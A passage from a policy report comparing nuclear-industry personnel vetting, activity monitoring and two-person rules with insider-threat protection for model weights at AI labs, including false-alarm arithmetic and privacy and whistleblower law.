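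The nuclear rules also make the government responsible for defending plants against threats beyond the DBT. When an AI developer rules a state-compromised insider out of scope, no law makes anyone else responsible for defending against that insider. The FBI can investigate, as it did at OpenAI, but it generally gets involved after the employer has noticed something.

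## Vetting staff before and after they are given access

The European code asks AI developers to run background checks on anyone who could reach unreleased weights, but it doesn't list what a check should cover. American reactor owners must follow 10 CFR 73.56, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, which prescribes what they must find out about a person, who decides on access and how often they must repeat the checks. The NRC first published the rule in 1991 and strengthened it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*, it is meant to protect the plant against an insider threat.

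The rule requires "high assurance" that each person is "trustworthy and reliable" and poses no unreasonable risk to the public, including the risk of sabotage. It gives no error rate for "high assurance". The main difference from a security clearance is that the plant's owner, rather than the government, makes the decision. An AI lab could therefore copy much of the arrangement without waiting for a government to clear its staff.

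The case of an invented applicant, Renata, shows how the steps work. She grew up in Brazil, took a doctorate in machine learning in Zurich and moved to the United States 18 months ago on a work visa. She applies for two jobs, one at a nuclear plant, maintaining software for its control systems from an office in another city, and one at an AI lab in San Francisco, helping to train new models.

### What a plant must find out first

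Besides people who enter the plant, the rule covers anyone whose duties let them take actions "by electronic means", on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. It also covers guards, alarm station operators and the officials who decide on access. Renata would never see the reactor, but because of her software job she would probably go through the same vetting as a control room operator.

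The plant cannot start vetting an applicant until she signs a consent form, which also lets it share what it learns with other plants. She may check the information it collects and correct mistakes. She can withdraw her consent at any time, but that ends her application, and other plants can see that she withdrew. If she refuses consent or falsifies her history, the plant can turn her down for that alone.

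The plant then confirms her identity by checking her social security number, immigration status and fingerprints. It also checks her employment over the past three years. It must contact every employer from the most recent year and, for the two years before that, the one she worked for longest in each month. Renata spent half of the three years in Zurich, so the university has to confirm that she registered and received grades. If it does not answer within three business days, the plant records this and finds another source. The plant must also interview references who are neither close relatives nor members of her household, review her credit history, and evaluate her entire criminal record from the FBI.

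A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist oversees the last part. Renata takes a standardized test for personality disturbances that could make her untrustworthy or unreliable, and the clinician sets the score thresholds in advance. Most applicants have an interview only if their scores cross a threshold. People in critical jobs always have one, including staff with administrative control over the plant's computer networks, so Renata may well be in this group.

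The investigation is weakest for applicants like Renata. When an applicant lacks seven years of American credit history, the plant must document its attempts to get financial information from the other country, but it does not have to obtain any. The criminal check relies on FBI records, and the rule has no matching instruction for police records abroad. Renata could pass with most of her adult life unexamined. The plant would know about the gap, which is some help to the official deciding on her access.

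### The decision and the years after it

That person is the reviewing official, an employee whom the plant has also vetted. The official may not approve Renata until all the required information is in, but may refuse her earlier if something disqualifying turns up. The information is valid for only 30 days. If the official refuses her, no other plant may let her in, even with an escort, until she has gone through the full process again.

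If the plant refuses an applicant access, it must tell her why, let her add information and give her an impartial internal review by managers independent of the first decision. She can see her file, though the plant may black out the names of people who spoke about her. She has no access during the review, so a slow appeal mostly hurts her and poses little risk to the plant.

After staff are given access, their colleagues help to vet them, which the NRC calls behavioral observation. Everyone with access must pass an exam on spotting worrying behaviour, take a refresher about once a year and report concerns about others. Each report goes to the reviewing official, who reassesses the person's access and suspends or ends it if in doubt. Staff must also report their own arrests, charges and court appearances, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets, and the official must reconsider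 their access the same day.

A supervisor reviews each person every year. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in critical jobs. People in critical jobs also repeat the psychological assessment at least every five years. If the plant misses one of these deadlines, it has to withdraw the person's access until it completes the overdue step.

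If someone is arrested at a random point in the five years between scheduled checks and doesn't report it, the plant will learn of it two and a half years later on average. Self-reporting avoids this delay for honest people. Behavioral observation avoids it only if somebody notices and speaks up, which did not happen effectively in Mobley's case.

### What the NRC wants to relax

The NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 would loosen several of these steps. In the announcement, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). The rule would also change the standard from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance". The NRC treats this as only a change of wording, because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice.

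The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* (§ 73.120) sets out a lighter version of the program for some newly designed reactors.

| Step | § 73.56 today | Proposed § 73.56 | § 73.120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological assessment | Before access; repeated within 5 years for critical jobs | Same | None |
| Criminal recheck | Within 5 years; 3 for critical jobs | Within 5 years for all; 10 with government monitoring | Within 10 years |
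| Credit recheck | Alongside the criminal recheck | None | No set interval |
| Annual review | By a supervisor | By a supervisor, only where contact is too rare to judge the person | By the reviewing official |
| Behavioral observation | Exam and yearly refresher | Same | Duty to report, with no set training; observers may use video |

The proposal would keep the first credit check and drop the later ones. In the NRC's experience, repeat credit checks add little to what criminal history updates and colleagues' reports reveal. That is plausible for most staff, but a credit file is one of the few records that might show an employee's finances collapsing, as Smirnov's did in Russia. It is less likely to show sudden wealth, because someone selling secrets may have no debts.

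"Government monitoring" mainly means the FBI's Rap Back service, which notifies a plant when police records show new criminal activity by staff it has enrolled. Plants that join could wait ten years between full criminal checks. For recorded crimes, this looks like an improvement on the current rule, because the plant would no longer have to wait for the next check to learn of them.

The NRC would also randomly test most employees for drugs and alcohol less often, but keep the present rate for people in jobs critical to safety or security. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, reported from an NRC presentation that 1,174 workers failed such tests in 2025, the most in five years. The figure is better evidence about reliability than about malice. A large part of the nuclear program is designed to detect ordinary human failings, and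 a saboteur may well be sober and pass these tests.

The insider mitigation program would stay much the same, but some plants could be exempt from it. To qualify, a plant's owner would have to show, without relying on guards, operators or any other active measure, that the attackers in the design basis threat could not cause a large release of radiation. The plant would then be exempt from the rest of § 73.55, which contains the insider program, and would vet its staff under § 73.120 instead. Since the design basis threat includes insiders, the owner's analysis would presumably have to assume one.

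An AI lab could reason the same way. If its systems made it impossible for even a researcher helping an intelligence agency to extract the weights, the lab would need to know less about each researcher. No lab has publicly made that case for its weights, and it would be harder to make for ideas that people can remember.

Comments on the proposal closed on July 27. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the same executive order. The security proposal was therefore still pending then, and plants have to follow the current § 73.56 until the NRC adopts a final version.

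### From periodic rechecks to continuous vetting

The American government has gone further with its own cleared workforce. It used to reinvestigate people with a secret clearance every ten years and those with a top secret clearance every five, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Personnel Now Receiving Continuous Security Vetting*. A set of reforms called Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaces those reinvestigations with continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs continuous vetting for much of the government, stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026).

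DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks of records on criminal activity, terrorism, foreign travel, finances and credit, as well as other public records. When a check produces an alert, staff confirm that it is valid and concerns the right person. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance. They can also work with the person to fix a problem, such as a debt, before it gets worse. DCSA (2022) presents this early intervention as a main advantage over the old investigations, which might have reached the same person years later.

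About 948,000 private contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies nearly four million people altogether. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. It rated 92 percent low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, which amounts to about 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months.

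Contractors complain about the delays. An executive at MANTECH told an advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs or programs. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and involve companies' security officers. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information on how it handles alerts, and that some of the people who trigger them are hard to reach.

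Faster checks do not necessarily predict insider threats better. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed an earlier form of the continuous vetting system, which covered about three-quarters of the eligible workforce in executive agencies as of March 2021. It found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had set the enrollment requirements, had not assessed how well the program performed. Continuous vetting also relies on written records, and Leonid Smirnov's growing poverty and Rodney Wilkinson's politics would probably not have appeared in any of the databases it uses. It covers a person's life outside work, so activity monitoring is needed to detect an engineer copying files.

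### How well vetting predicts insider acts

There is little direct evidence that vetting works, partly because hostile employees are so rare. Suppose that 10,000 vetted employees include ten hostile ones, the illustrative rate used earlier, and that employers eventually catch five. Five cases are far too few to show which test scores or credit problems distinguish them from the other 9,995. Nor can anyone find out what rejected applicants would have done. A nuclear plant can therefore prove that it carried out every check without being able to show that the checks removed the right people.

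Studies of more common misconduct give a rough idea of what tests can achieve. A 2012 analysis led by the psychologist Chad Van Iddekinge pooled research on integrity tests, which ask job applicants about honesty and rule-breaking. After correcting for measurement error, it found a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and misconduct at work, which means the tests accounted for about a tenth of the variation. They predicted misconduct that people admitted to much better than misconduct in employers' records. These tests also differ from the clinical ones used at reactors, and petty theft is very different from espionage, so the result is at best a reason for modest expectations.

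The record with spies is also discouraging. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. American government research on convicted spies has found that most decided to spy after they got their clearances, which no check at hiring could have detected.

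That finding favours the parts of the nuclear program that continue after hiring, but those parts depend on colleagues reporting concerns. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. An Air Force inquiry later found that some people in his unit had deliberately not reported everything they knew to security officials, although they had a duty to report, as reactor staff do.

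Vetting can still catch false identities, which matter more as companies hire people they never meet. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean worker using a stolen American identity. He had passed several video interviews and a background check, which accurately described the person whose identity he had stolen. Checking his fingerprints or meeting him in person might have exposed him.

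Vetting may also deter people who expect to fail it, though nobody can count them. It appears to lower the share of hostile insiders by an unknown amount, probably much less than the tenfold reduction needed to match cutting an access list from 1,000 people to 100.

### The same checks at an AI lab

AI labs publish little about how they vet people. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework specifies which records the company checks or how often it repeats the check. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had begun screening staff and recruits more closely because of concern about Chinese espionage. An AI lab could easily adopt some steps of § 73.56 voluntarily, but others would need legal backing.

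The coverage rule transfers best to AI labs. A lab could vet everyone who can read or change weights, the administrators who control permissions, and the people who do the vetting. At the lab described in the earlier table of roles, this would include most of the research staff.

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. The nuclear rule imposes similar duties, but the Act does not require the employer to offer an independent review.

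Criminal records are harder for a lab to check. Federal law gives nuclear plants access to the FBI's fingerprint files, but a private employer without such a law generally has to rely on court records and commercial databases, which can miss cases in places the applicant did not mention. A lab also could not simply enroll its researchers in Rap Back. In California, where most of the leading American labs are based, an employer must make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions, and must weigh the offence against the job. It may ask about an arrest that is awaiting trial, but it cannot penalize someone for an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. A lab could ask staff to report arrests, as nuclear plants do, but it would have far less freedom to act on the answers.

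California also forbids most employers to use credit reports, except for jobs with access to trade secrets. That exception should cover a researcher who trains models, but it would help little with Renata, whose American report would show only 18 months of rent and phone bills. The lab would have to make a deliberate effort to get her police records from Brazil and Switzerland, as the plant would.

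The psychological assessment faces the most legal obstacles. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to require a medical examination before making a job offer. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a widely used clinical personality test was a medical examination, even though the employer had used it to choose people for promotion. After making an offer, a lab could require the test if it did so for everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone starts work, the lab would need to show that the test relates to the job and serves a business necessity. Private employers also cannot use polygraphs to screen most applicants. Because little evidence supports these tests, this is probably the step a lab loses least by leaving out.

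Behavioral observation needs no special legal power, but it would fit poorly in a research company. A reactor crew works together on site, while researchers may work from home at odd hours. Researchers also argue in public about whether their employers are acting safely. A manager could treat that dissent as a warning sign, and staff who feared this might stop speaking up. A lab could reduce the risk by limiting reports to specific conduct, such as asking for access without a work reason or hiding an outside job, and by sending them to someone outside the employee's management chain. The nuclear practice of telling people the reasons for a decision and offering them a review would also help.

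Information sharing among employers would be the hardest part of nuclear vetting for labs to copy. Reactor owners can see one another's access denials because the NRC requires it. AI researchers move quickly between rival companies, and a former employer may confirm only job titles and dates. A private list of people whom no leading lab would hire could stop a known thief from getting another job, but it would resemble a blacklist and, without a statute authorizing it, would probably lead to lawsuits.

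### Nationality and security clearances

Renata's nationality matters differently in the two systems. Section 73.56 requires the plant to check a foreign national's immigration status and to try to fill gaps in the record, but it does not make citizenship a condition of access. The proposed rule would remove the immigration check from the regulation but keep it in the guidance. Separate export rules can limit which nuclear technology a foreign employee may see.

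Two sets of discrimination rules apply to the lab. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects workers of any immigration status against discrimination by national origin. A lab that turned away Brazilians, or investigated only its Chinese-born staff, would seriously risk breaking it. A separate immigration statute forbids discrimination by citizenship status, but it mainly protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents, and does not cover people on temporary work visas, like Renata. Employers may limit a job to citizens where a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

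Export controls complicate vetting. If a lab shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat it as an export to that person's country, which may require a licence. The Justice Department has warned employers that these rules do not entitle them to hire only citizens. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic went further than ordinary practice, because it covered every foreign national. If Renata had worked there, it would have applied to her whatever a background check had found.

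Some people want the government to take over the vetting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that labs would eventually need "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", constant monitoring and strict separation of information. Clearances would give labs checks they lack, including checks of government records, travel data and whatever intelligence agencies know about an applicant's contacts, which would help fill in Renata's time as a student in Zurich.

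The existing clearance system does not fit, however. The government grants clearances for handling classified information, and model weights are companies' private property. A lab with classified contracts can get some of its staff cleared for that work, but it cannot order a clearance for an employee just because she can read its weights. Congress or the president would have to create a new category, or the government would have to classify the weights, which would affect everything else the lab does with them.

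Clearances are also generally open only to American citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare expertise. This rule would exclude Renata and a large part of the field. Using papers from a major AI conference in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that slightly more leading researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China than in the United States. Many of those who studied in China have since become citizens or may do so, but a lab could not replace the rest quickly. Citizenship is also not much of a safeguard in itself, since Ames and Teixeira were both Americans with clearances.

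A program modelled on § 73.56 would avoid the citizenship bar. Congress could let labs submit fingerprints to the FBI, join Rap Back and ask the government whether it knows of a reason to deny someone access to model weights. The lab would still make the decision, and the applicant could challenge it. Renata could get the job on the same terms as an American colleague. But the lab would still know less about her than about someone who had lived in the country for thirty years, and it would have to decide how much access to give her before it knew more.

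## Monitoring what staff do with their access

A lab that hires Renata before it knows much about her can still watch how she uses the access it gives her. Activity monitoring means recording and reviewing what staff do with the systems and data they can reach. It can detect people who turned hostile after their background check, and unlike behavioral observation, it does not depend on a colleague noticing and reporting a concern. It can also be slow, as it was in both Google cases.

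### From a log entry to an investigation

The US government has published the most detailed instructions. A 2011 executive order told agencies that handle classified information to set up insider threat programs, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet the 26 minimum standards that followed.

Agencies' ordinary audit logs cover logins, files opened, changed or deleted, uploads and downloads, printing, changes to permissions, and any use of administrator rights. On classified networks, agencies must also run "user activity monitoring", which captures keystrokes, screens and the full content of emails and chats, and tracks files when they are renamed or moved. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a technical bulletin, adds that every record must be linked to a specific user.

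Software compares these records with rules called triggers and sends alerts to a central team, or hub. Analysts there add context from personnel files, travel records and building entry logs. Suppose Renata copies two terabytes of training data at eleven at night. If an analyst finds that she joined a new project last week and her team had planned the transfer, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the copy, the hub opens a preliminary inquiry and may then refer the case to the personnel department, the security office or the FBI.

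The task force also wants checks on the analysts, who can read a lot about their colleagues. Some programs have supervisors or outsiders review what the analysts look at. The task force advises keeping the details of the triggers from the IT department, because its administrators have the widest access and need extra monitoring.

### What counts as normal work

A trigger needs a baseline of normal behaviour to compare against. To build one for the research system *elicit*, Maloof and Stephens (2007) collected 91 million events, such as file reads, searches and print jobs, from more than 3,900 users of a real company's internal network. They wrote 76 detectors that compared people with their own past, with others in the same job, or with the people they emailed and worked with. One detector counted the documents a person opened in 15 minutes and raised an alert if the number was very unlikely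 given that person's history. Another measured how many documents came from outside the person's circle of contacts.

Three specialists who had worked on real insider cases decided how unusual an activity had to be to trigger an alert. The system combined the alerts to estimate the probability that the person was a malicious insider, and referred anyone above 0.5 to an analyst.

Monitoring staff is much easier at a reactor, because work on safety equipment has to follow written procedures. NRC rules also require plants to log who enters and leaves most vital areas. A security officer can compare the log with the day's work orders and ask about any entry that doesn't match one. Research has no work orders, so similar records are harder to interpret at a lab.

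| Record | What would stand out at a reactor | Why it may be innocent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Badge use | Entry to a vital area with no matching work order | Researchers keep odd hours and visit other teams |
| File reads and queries | Studying drawings of a system outside one's job | People learn by reading other teams' code and results |
| Approvals | Signing off a step that the procedure doesn't contain | Reviewers approve new and unusual changes every day |
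| Transfers | Carrying out parts or material without paperwork | Training and testing models involves moving huge files |

Renata may move a hundred terabytes one week and almost nothing for the next month. If the lab sets the alert threshold above her busiest week, it will miss a good deal of theft, but a lower threshold will flag her whenever she has a deadline. AI agents make her normal activity harder to define, since an agent with her permissions could open thousands of files in an hour. The lab would need to record which actions were hers and which were the agent's.

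The detectors in *elicit* also look for people acting outside their duties, which assumes that those duties are clearly defined. A thief whose job gives him access to the files he wants, as Ding's did, would look much less unusual.

A lab can still make a few activities as predictable as reactor work. It could require staff to register any copy of model weights in advance and make it through one approved service, so that an unregistered copy would stand out immediately. This would not affect most research, but it would do much less to protect algorithmic insights than to protect weights.

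### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, one of whom is hostile, and a detector that catches 80 percent of hostile staff and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The detector would wrongly flag about ten people, so even if it caught the hostile one, most of the staff it flagged would be innocent.

- The expected number of correct flags is 1 × 0.80 = 0.8.
- The expected number of false flags is 999 × 0.01 = 9.99, or about 10.
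- The chance that a flagged person is hostile is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.99), or about 7 percent.

About 93 percent of the people the detector flags are innocent. The detector is usually right about any one person, but there are 999 innocent people for every hostile one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags. If only one employee in 10,000 were hostile, more than 99 percent of the people flagged would be innocent.

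A second signal of the same quality helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent people who set off the first are no more likely than other innocent people to set off the second.

| Rule | Hostile staff flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.80 | 10 | 7% |
| Two independent signals, both required | 0.64 | 0.1 | 86% |
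| Two independent signals, either enough | 0.96 | 20 | 5% |
| Both required, but half the people wrongly flagged by one are also flagged by the other | 0.64 | 5 | 11% |

Requiring both signals turns a weak suspicion into a strong one, though the lab misses the hostile employee 36 percent of the time instead of 20. The last row is probably closer to what a lab would get from two computer logs. A researcher with a deadline works late and copies a lot of data, so both signals fire for the same innocent reason. Signals from different sources should share fewer innocent causes. *Detecting Malicious Insiders in Military Networks* recommends combining records from printers, logins, card readers and telephones, and found that this gives earlier and more accurate warning.

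The number of false alerts also depends on whether the error rate is per day or per year. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of staff every working day, a lab with 1,000 staff will get about 2,500 false alerts a year.

Nuclear weapons laboratories have faced this problem with polygraphs. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test more accurate than the evidence supported. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Reducing that number to 39 would mean missing eight of the ten spies. The council advised that if agencies used such screening at all, a failed test should only start a detailed investigation and not itself justify action against the employee. In 2006 the Department of Energy began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening,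 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The same advice applies to activity monitoring. A 7 percent chance is more than 70 times the starting chance of 0.1 percent, which justifies a closer look at the records, but it is far too low to justify suspending anyone.

### How detectors have done in tests

Maloof and Stephens ran one of the few published tests of insider detection on a real network. A separate team used their own ordinary accounts to act out theft scenarios based on public spy cases, and the researchers did not know what the scenarios were. Their detection system caught the insider on 16 of the 19 days when one was active. It also flagged 23 of about 1,548 active users on an average day, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent.

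On a day with one active insider, a flagged person therefore had about a 4 percent chance of being the insider. The ranking was more useful than the flag. On 15 of the 19 days, the insider had the highest or second-highest score in the company, so an analyst who looked at only two people a day would have found nearly all the insiders on the full list. But on most days a company has no active insider, and both people would be innocent. If an insider were active on 19 of the 250 working days in a year, the analyst would review 500 names and find an insider 15 times, or 3 percent of the time.

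Two of the system's weaknesses matter for AI labs. It missed the scenario in which an employee collected software, because its detectors concentrated on documents. Administrative staff, who were 10 percent of users, accounted for 39 percent of false alarms, because their jobs involved a lot of activity across many departments. At a lab, people who support many research teams would probably be flagged wrongly for the same reason. The test was also small, with six completed runs, and the testers kept their thefts separate from their normal work, which real thieves may not do.

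Later studies used real data as well. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues searched eight months of monitored computer use and found many kinds of planted insider activity that they had not designed the system to look for. That is encouraging for labs, because people who steal from them may not behave like the spies of the 1980s.

Most recent papers instead use data sets from CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes the most popular one, which covers 1,000 employees over 18 months. It contains nearly 33 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted for 70 employees. That makes 7 percent of the workforce malicious, 70 times the rate in the example above. The detector from that example would correctly flag 56 people and wrongly flag about nine, so 86 percent of the people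 it flagged would be hostile, instead of 7 percent. An excellent result on CERT data can therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector would work at a real company.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) treats the CERT data as real, but the company in it is simulated. *Chimera* (2025) points out that both the normal and the malicious behaviour in such data sets are artificial, and that detectors often raise many false alarms in new settings. The hybrid framework's results still show the trade-off between reducing false alarms and catching insiders. Requiring more evidence before raising an alert cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6. Another version raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but caught almost nobody.

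Detectors built on language models can still raise many false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested them as insider-threat analysts on synthetic company records. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines how many culprits a detector finds with how often its accusations are right. But their baseline false-alarm rates were 2.1 and 81.3 percent. In a company of 1,000 people, DeepSeek would wrongly flag about 21 and Llama more than 800. A lab buying a detector should first ask for its false-alarm rate on the lab's own staff.

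Government agencies have far more experience, but they publish almost nothing about how often their programs catch anyone. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a project partly to build mathematical models that forecast the accuracy of detection systems. The project also tested messages that might make a spy react differently from other staff, such as a hint that the security team may notice certain file searches. Most people doing legitimate searches would ignore the hint, but a spy might stop searching. This method could suit a lab because it does not need a baseline of normal research.

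### What AI labs disclose about their programs

The labs say they monitor staff but give few details. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Under its scaling policy, it plans to go further by logging all critical development work and searching the logs with AI.

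Job advertisements are more specific. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) that Anthropic has posted 33 insider-threat jobs this year, up from 14 last year, and OpenAI 22, up from 9, according to the recruitment data firm Revelio Labs. OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator whose work would closely resemble that of the government's hub, piecing together evidence from logs, access records, digital forensics and interviews with the help of the personnel, legal and IT departments.

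According to a court filing in the bugging case, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The record of those queries later helped investigators, but staff found the device, and there is no public sign that the queries raised an alert when he made them. The case therefore only partly supports the OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Reuters, reported by AsiaOne, that the company's recent actions showed its security program "doing its job". No leading lab appears to have published how many alerts it investigates or how many prove false.

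### Privacy and labour law

Critics object that this monitoring invades employees' privacy, and in Europe much of it may be illegal. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a lawful reason to collect personal data and must collect no more than necessary, so a lab would find it hard to justify recording every keystroke in a Munich office. Employees' consent rarely counts, because they can't freely refuse. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages without first telling him how far its monitoring went. German employers also need the agreement of their works council, which represents the staff, before they introduce technology that can monitor behaviour.

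American law is more permissive, and employers can generally monitor their own systems for business reasons, especially if staff have agreed to it. New York requires written notice, and California gives employees a right to know what personal data their employer holds. Federal labour law also forbids employers from spying on union organising, wherever the messages are stored.

A lab can answer much of this objection by monitoring assets more closely than people. A log of every read of the weights and every change to permissions contains little about anyone's private life. Normal behaviour also varies less in such a log than in a record of everything an employee types, so the log should produce fewer false alarms. The National Insider Threat Task Force similarly advises that triggers should relate rationally to insider threats and that staff should know about the program. But a log of file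 access doesn't record conversations, so a lab worried about leaked insights will be tempted to read messages as well.

### Loss of trust

Monitoring may also make staff less loyal. A 2022 analysis led by the psychologist Daniel Ravid pooled 94 samples and found that electronic monitoring of workers' performance slightly increased their stress and did not improve their performance. Workers resented it less when employers were open about it. In 2022 experiments led by the management researcher Chase Thiel, people who knew they were being watched were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. Neither study looked at security monitoring or espionage, but grievance is one of the motives that security managers worry about most.

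How the lab treats staff it wrongly flags probably matters more than how many logs it keeps. With about 12 false flags for every correct one, most staff who meet an investigator will have done nothing wrong. The lab can check the records before it approaches anyone, close most cases without telling the person's manager, and keep old alerts out of promotion decisions. If investigators question or suspend every flagged person, a lab of 1,000 will soon make many loyal employees resentful.

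### Whistleblowers

Someone preparing to report a safety problem may open files outside their project, copy documents and contact outsiders. A thief may do the same, so a good detector will tend to flag both. Monitoring went badly at the American Food and Drug Administration, which began investigating around 2010 whether five of its scientists were leaking confidential information. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. Its software captured their screens and keystrokes, along with messages they had sent to members of Congress and to lawyers.

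In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said the three had violated policies on sensitive information and were not dismissed for speaking out. The researchers said they had not gone beyond their jobs, and feared that the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

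*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026), a commentary, treats the dismissals as evidence that labs police their safety staff more strictly than themselves. It also gives Wang's account that an IT error caused her to open an executive's email by accident and that she reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not explained the individual cases, so outsiders can't tell whether the incident contributed to her dismissal. If staff believe it did, they will be less willing to report their own mistakes, and the lab will lose the explanations it needs to clear false alarms. It is also unclear whether activity monitoring played any part in the dismissals.

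The law protects some disclosures:

- **Trade secrets.** Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, people cannot be held liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law.
- **California.** SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
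- **The European Union.** The Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law through internal channels or to the authorities, and makes the employer prove that any punishment was unrelated. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

Researchers who talk to an evaluator like METR mostly depend on their employer's policies for protection, because METR is not a government authority and is usually not their lawyer. A lab that invites evaluators in should therefore state in writing which staff may talk to them and what they may share. Nuclear workers have clearer protection. NRC rules forbid a plant to punish employees who raise safety concerns with their employer or the agency, and the NRC can fine a plant that does so or suspend its licence.

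These laws apply after an employer has retaliated, by which time monitoring may already have exposed the person. A lab can reduce that risk by not letting contact with regulators or lawyers trigger an inquiry. It can also give a person outside the security team, ideally someone who reports to the board, the power to stop an inquiry that concerns a safety complaint. The task force recommends including whistleblower protection officials when an agency designs its program. A lab should still be able to investigate an employee for theft, such as copying the weights, even if that employee has made a safety complaint.

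## The two-person rule and colluding insiders

The two-person rule gives a colleague the chance to stop an insider's act, which monitoring usually detects afterward. An insider who is never alone with something sensitive has to recruit an accomplice or fool the colleague present.

### What the second person must know and see

The U.S. Air Force applies the rule to nuclear weapons by designating "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. According to its 2013 instruction, the aim is to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure on a weapon.

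Two people working together will not necessarily notice each other's sabotage. An older Department of Energy order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, required both people to belong to a special assurance program for such work. Each also needed enough technical knowledge to recognise a wrong step in that particular task, and had to be in a position to detect it. If two people are replacing a part in a warhead and one is a guard who has never seen the inside of one, he could watch the whole job and miss the sabotage. A qualified technician who is filling in forms with her back to the bench could miss it too.

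Written procedures make it much easier for the second person to check the work, because that person can compare each step with the text. The Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires staff to follow approved written procedures when they work on nuclear explosives. It also requires yearly training on the two-person concept.

A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from serving on two-person teams that could gain access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorized use, and someone who knows it could probably mislead a partner more easily than most people could.

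### Where nuclear rules require two people

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* (§ 73.46) covers civilian facilities that hold weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. At least two people must be involved whenever anyone enters the rooms where a facility stores or processes the material. Two people must watch every shipment being packed, check its weight, measure its contents and inspect its seals. Repairs to alarms and barriers also require two trained people.

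Even so, Lyman (2013), in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, complained that the NRC had never imposed an "explicit, comprehensive" two-person rule, even at these facilities. The complaint is fair, because § 73.46 requires two people in the room but doesn't require each to understand the other's work or keep it in view. It separately requires continuous observation of people in the room and lets the facility choose the method.

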